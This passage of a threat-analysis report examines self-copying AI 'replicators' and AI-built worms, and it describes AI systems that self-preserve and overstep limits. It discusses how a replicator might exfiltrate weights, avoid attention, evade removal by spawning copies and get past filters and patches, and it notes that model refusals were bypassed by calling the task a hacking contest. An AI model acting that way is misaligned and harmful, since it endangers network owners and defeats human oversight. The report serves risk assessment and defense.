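The laboratory worms of 2026 were slow, made many mistakes and spread through undefended networks. A later AI replicator, meaning an AI system that copies itself to new machines and directs its own spread, could be much more capable. Such a replicator would escape some of the limits on past worms but not others, and it would face a few new ones. The table separates a replicator that needs its hosts for a goal of its own from one that a person launches to destroy data.

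| Limit | Replicator that needs its hosts | Replicator launched to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Mostly kept | Removed |
| Coding errors | Weakened | Weakened |
| Chance | Fewer attackers' slips; victims' escapes remain | Same |
| Patching | Weakened | Weakened |
| Filters that look for known code | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |
| Firewalls and divided networks | Kept, if well configured | Kept, if well configured |
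| Offline backups | Kept | Kept |
| Central removal | Kept only where the spread depends on one service | Same |
| Deterrence | Removed, perhaps reversed | Weakened |
| Need for a large model and suitable processors | New | New |

### Aim

A replicator might have a goal that doesn't involve destruction, such as earning money or finishing a long task that somebody set. Air and colleagues, citing earlier theoretical work, argue that an agent with a long-term goal does better if it survives, controls more resources and is hard to shut down. This gives the replicator a reason to keep its hosts working and avoid attention, as Conficker's operators had. Destroying its hosts would weaken it, as it weakened Witty, because the replicator runs its model on their processors.

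A replicator that needs its hosts is unlikely to wipe them en masse, but it might still do other serious harm. It might disable security software, take processors that a hospital needs, or damage the machines of people who try to remove it. The npm worm of May 2026 already deleted files when a victim canceled a stolen token. A replicator that had found computing power elsewhere would also have less reason to spare its hosts.

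A frontier model acting on its own would first have to copy its weights out of its developer's servers and find hardware powerful enough to run them. A person who launches an open-weight model avoids the first problem and can avoid most of the second by choosing a small model. Attackers' aims probably limited past damage the most, and that limit is gone if the person wants to destroy data.

Halstead and Righetti asked how likely it was that at least one attacker of each kind would be willing to launch a data-damaging worm in a given year, if able. For individual professional hackers, of whom there may be 10,000 to 100,000, their own median estimate was 85%. The median among superforecasters, who have very good records in forecasting tournaments, was 99%. For teams of about ten experienced hackers, Halstead and Righetti estimated 4%, the median expert 60% and the median superforecaster 90%.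 Such different estimates suggest that nobody knows how restrained organized groups would be.

### Errors and chance

A capable replicator could test its code before release. Running two copies side by side would have exposed Code Red's fixed seed, because both would have tried the same addresses. A replicator could also fix errors after release. Code Red's first version kept failing until somebody wrote a second, but a copy that noticed it was finding no victims could look for the reason.

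An AI replicator would also make its own mistakes. Guan and colleagues list typical ones for small models, such as writing attack code with syntax errors, losing track of which connection leads to which machine, and trying to gain administrator privileges on a machine before getting into it. In Air and colleagues' tests, runs that reached the stage of copying the model usually failed because the agent ran out of room for its working text or a transfer timed out. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes.

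Such mistakes differ from copy to copy, so they are less likely to stop a whole outbreak. But all the copies run the same model with much the same instructions, so they may share a blind spot, such as a kind of decoy machine that fools them all. A repair also has to reach the other copies, and defenders could block the channel that carries it, as they did with Conficker's domain names.

Fewer errors would not always mean more damage. Morris's mistake made his worm overload the machines it infected, and most of NotPetya's measured cost came from its unplanned spread abroad. Without these errors, both worms would have caused less disruption, though the Morris worm would also have stayed hidden for longer.

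The early discovery of WannaCry's kill switch was so valuable because a single action stopped nearly every copy. A replicator without a kill switch would leave less for a lucky researcher to find. Victims would still have lucky escapes, but fewer of them if the attacker were patient. Maersk's server in Ghana survived NotPetya because it had no power when the worm struck. If NotPetya had spread quietly for a month before wiping anything, the power would have come back and the worm could have reached that server too.

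### Patching and filtering

A single patch is less likely to stop a replicator that works out its attacks as it goes. Suppose it knows five flaws that could let it into a certain kind of machine, and that owners have patched each flaw on 90% of these machines. If the patches are independent of each other, the share of machines with all five is

0.9⁵ = 0.59

so 41% are open to attack, compared with 10% for a worm that uses only one of the flaws. In practice patches go together, because an owner who has turned on automatic updates receives all of them. If the same 10% of owners had missed every patch, the replicator could still enter only 10% of the machines. Patches also do nothing about default passwords or stolen credentials, which a replicator can use as well.

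Filters that look for a worm's known code would lose most of their value, because they relied on one detection protecting against every copy. If each copy writes its own attack code, defenders have to go back to blocking infected machines one at a time. Air and colleagues found that their agents moved the model's files in four different ways and set up each new machine differently. A cap on how many new addresses a computer can contact would not help much either, since a replicator may spend an hour on a single target.

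A firewall that rejects unrequested connections would still work, because it does not need to recognize the attack. Halstead and Righetti also point out that modern security systems look for unusual activity as well as known code. These systems might detect an infected computer scanning a network even if the worm used a zero-day, and that could keep the worm from spreading far.

An AI replicator's slower pace would give defenders more time. At one attempt an hour, the best open-weight model in Air and colleagues' main test would make a new copy about every three hours, so the outbreak would shrink if defenders removed each copy faster than that on average. Three hours is much longer than the seconds they had against Slammer, but companies typically take days to detect an intrusion.

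### Isolation, backups, removal and deterrence

Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into isolated parts and making wider use of "zero trust", an approach that requires authorization for every connection, even within a company's own network. Both measures would probably have slowed NotPetya, which used stolen passwords to spread through whole companies. A capable replicator could look for mistakes in these barriers, and a large network is likely to have some.

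A program can't reach a backup that is disconnected from every network, however capable the program is. Connected backups are much less safe, because malware with administrator privileges can often encrypt or delete them. An attacker could still spoil offline backups by corrupting the original files for weeks before anyone noticed, so that recent copies were bad too. Backups also don't prevent data theft.

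GitHub could delete the npm worms' packages because everybody downloaded them from one place. No single company distributes a replicator that breaks into machines directly and runs an open-weight model, though such a replicator may still rely on some central services. In a minority of successful runs, Air and colleagues' agents chose on their own to download the model from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, instead of copying it from the previous machine. Hugging Face could refuse such downloads, but the agents could go back to copying. Cloud companies could also switch off infected machines they rent out.

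Deterrence would still affect people who launch replicators, though they might hope that a worm making its own decisions would be harder to trace to them. States would have at least as much reason to fear blowback as before, because an adaptive worm is harder to control than NotPetya was.

The threat of arrest would not deter a replicator acting on its own. Conficker's operators apparently responded to attention by leaving their botnet alone, but a replicator that risks only deletion could try to protect itself from removal by making more copies. More copies would also be easier to notice, though.

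### Limits that ordinary worms did not have

Slammer could run on any machine it infected, but an AI replicator needs processors that can run its model. Suppose that taking over one machine uses h hours of a GPU's time, and that a share g of the victims have a suitable GPU. If G machines are running the model, then

dG/dt = gG/h

and the replicator's computing power doubles every 0.69h/g hours. On the Toronto test network, 15% of the machines had a GPU. At that share, and with one hour of GPU time for each takeover, the doubling time would be about four and a half hours. If only one machine in a thousand had a suitable GPU, it would be 29 days.

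Air and colleagues say that few servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs today, though they expect the number to grow. A replicator could search for those servers first, or rent one. A GPU that can run the smaller models in their study rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

Reasoning takes time even for the strongest models. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve a difficult test network. Running and moving a model also leaves signs that ordinary worms did not leave, including very large file transfers, unusual GPU activity and new programs for running it.

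The model may also refuse to take part. Qwen3.5-122B, the largest open-weight model in Air and colleagues' study, refused in 62% of runs against the first target, in none at the second step of a chain, and in 78% at the third. Describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test often got around these refusals, and an attacker can remove them entirely by retraining the model, so they would mainly stop careless attackers.

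An attacker can avoid most of these new limits by using AI only to write the worm. The AI finds a powerful exploit, and the worm carries it as fixed code that runs without a model. Such a worm could spread as fast as Slammer, but one patch or filter could stop it until the attacker prepared another. A worm that adapts to every target is harder to stop but much slower. An attacker could combine the two kinds, for instance by using adaptive copies to prepare each fast attack.

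### The elite-exploit bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti see the shortage of elite exploits like EternalBlue as the main obstacle to a fast, destructive worm. The NSA reportedly took nearly a year to find the flaw behind EternalBlue and write the exploit. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the work cost $182,000 to $910,000 in 2012 dollars, depending on whether one person or five did it. In contrast, a program that encrypts or wipes files now sells for about $1,000.

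Few elite exploits are detected. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to analyze Google's records of zero-days that attackers had exploited, and found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. They call the analysis preliminary, and it omits exploits that nobody has detected.

Writing the rest of the worm takes skill too. Halstead and Righetti estimate, from rough assumptions, that WannaCry took 3 to 25 person-months to develop, not counting the exploit. It still contained serious errors. They estimate an 8% chance that an individual professional hacker who already had an elite exploit could do this work within a year.

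A replicator might not need an elite exploit. Reviewers of Halstead and Righetti's study suggested three alternatives: combining many weaker exploits, relying on some action by users, and changing the worm's code after release. Halstead and Righetti left these out of their estimates but accept that AI might make them possible sooner. The Toronto worm supports this, since it took over most of a test network using known flaws and weak passwords. The study's estimates therefore apply better to a person who uses AI to write a worm that doesn't change than to a replicator that adapts.

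### The GovAI survey

Halstead and Righetti, of the AI policy research organization GovAI, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. Four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second round in December and January.

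The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the study. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates, and they could not discuss their answers. They received an average of about $700 each.

In the main question, respondents were asked to imagine that, by the end of 2025, an AI that anyone could download and that had no safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers to build elite exploits with three months of full-time work. The table compares their answers with a baseline in which AI did not improve further.

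| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage, baseline | About 12% | About 5% |
| Same, with the AI | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Same, with the AI | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The baseline chances look reasonable, since NotPetya was the only data-damaging worm to do about $10 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025, a rate of about 6% a year. But the baseline damage figures are much higher than the roughly $1 billion a year that such worms cost on average over that period, and Halstead and Righetti find them implausible. The increases are more informative than the totals. Both groups thought this kind of AI would make a $10 billion worm at least three times as likely, although the expert median is based on at most eight people.

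Halstead and Righetti also built a simple model. For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, they multiplied the chance of being able to launch a worm by the chance of being willing. If the result for class i is pᵢ, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

With Halstead and Righetti's median estimates, this gives about 4% a year without better AI, nearly all of it from states. Suppose AI then gives individual professional hackers a 25% chance of being able to build an elite exploit. If they have an 8% chance of managing the rest of the worm and an 85% chance of being willing, they add 1.7 percentage points. If the AI also does the rest of the work, they add about 20. Halstead and Righetti think an AI that could build such exploits would probably be good at the other tasks too.

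The model treats all hackers in a class as equally capable, which may hide much of the risk. Suppose instead that their abilities vary and 2% of them (25% times 8%) could build the worm. If only one hacker is willing to release it, there is a 2% chance that this hacker could build it, but if a hundred are willing, the chance that at least one could rises to 87%. Halstead and Righetti say that in hindsight they would have preferred a model that included the number of attackers.

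### How well current models build exploits

The survey predates Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. The median expert expected AI to reach the survey's threshold in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029 or 2030 (the study gives both dates for each group). Halstead and Righetti now think these forecasts were too cautious.

Until early 2026, models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser and succeeded twice. Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. It also wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, finishing the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

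Mythos has come close to building an elite exploit. One of its attacks took full control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system without a login or any user action, but too few machines run FreeBSD for the attack to meet the definition. Mythos also found eight ways to gain the highest privileges on Windows, but an attacker could use them only after getting into the machine. As of mid-2026, Halstead and Righetti knew of no single AI-built exploit that met all their criteria. The Mythos results came from expert teams with large computing budgets, so they don't show what a moderately skilled hacker could do in three months. Still, Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a freely available model as good as Mythos would meet the survey's threshold.

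Newer models are better at breaking into networks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated network that the institute built with stronger defenses than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models, with their safeguards turned off, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the new models also carried out original security research by themselves for the first time.

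This result is more relevant to an adaptive replicator than to a fast, fixed worm, because solving Zero Energy means finding a way through one defended network, while an elite exploit has to work on millions of machines.

Open-weight models matter most for both threats, because nobody can withdraw them or restore their safeguards. AISI found that the leading ones performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap also applied to Mythos, open-weight models would have caught up with it between August and November 2026, and would match the two models that solved Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027. The gap could be wider for building exploits than for cyber tasks in general.

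### Attack and defense over time

AI helps attackers write exploits and defenders write patches, but it does less to speed up installing those patches. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect better models to raise the risk from worms for between two weeks and three months after the models are released. They cite the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange mail servers, in which owners patched 80% of servers within ten days and more than 92% within 23. This was probably faster than usual, because attackers were already using the flaws. But if owners had patched the same share of the remaining vulnerable servers each day for the first ten days, about 85% of all servers would still have been vulnerable after one day. An AI that can build an exploit within hours could attack nearly all the servers before they were patched.

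In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result. It advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Connecting fewer systems helps even against flaws that have no patch.

Defenders could start to gain after six to 12 months. Software companies can use AI to find flaws before they release a product, while attackers must wait until they can get a copy. Apple, Google and Microsoft each release a major update about once a year, so software checked this way could replace older versions fairly soon. Devices that never receive updates would not benefit.

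The effect over several years is unclear. It depends on how many flaws remain to be found, how much new software people write and how well its makers check it.

Defenders can also get a head start if developers give them new models first. In a two-week project with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws, 14 of them serious. Mythos found thousands of zero-days, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and Anthropic at first gave only about 150 vetted organizations access to it. A head start helps most if attackers' models would have found the same flaws. Similar models may well find the same ones, but different instructions and supporting software could lead them to other flaws.

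Respondents to the GovAI survey considered a similar policy, under which four large software companies and three groups of vetted security researchers would have a model for four months before anyone could download it. The median respondent in each group of respondents thought this would reduce the risk compared with immediate release. Several respondents doubted that four months was enough, and some thought the later release would cancel much of the benefit. Respondents also expected safeguards on closed models to reduce the risk, mainly by stopping less skilled attackers.

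Even if AI helps attackers more than defenders, the number of worms could still fall. Halstead and Righetti give the example of an AI that mostly helps powerful states, which rarely want to release worms, while defenders use it to fix flaws that other attackers could exploit. The risk grows most if many individuals get the AI before defenders fix the flaws.

### Past damage as evidence about AI

Annual averages of past damage are a poor guide to the damage AI replicators could do, because they depend on limits that AI would change. The figure of about $1 billion a year comes from two worms, one with a kill switch and one with a deliberately narrow design. Anyone forecasting damage from AI replicators has to reconsider each of these limits.

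Some of the evidence still applies. The cost of losing a computer's data depends on the victim's business and backups, however the worm got in. Records of how quickly owners install patches also remain useful. But growth rates from Slammer or WannaCry are of little use for predicting the spread of a replicator that has to reason about each target. They do apply to a fixed worm that somebody wrote with AI.

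Past attackers' choices are partly reassuring, since only about four of the 17 worms on Johansmeyer's list damaged data. But AI could greatly increase the number of people able to release a worm. If each new worm had the same four-in-17 chance of damaging data, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of ten would do so.

No worm since 1988 has come close to $100 billion in damage by any reliable estimate. This is not strong evidence of safety, because there is little evidence that any attacker with an elite exploit tried to do that much harm.
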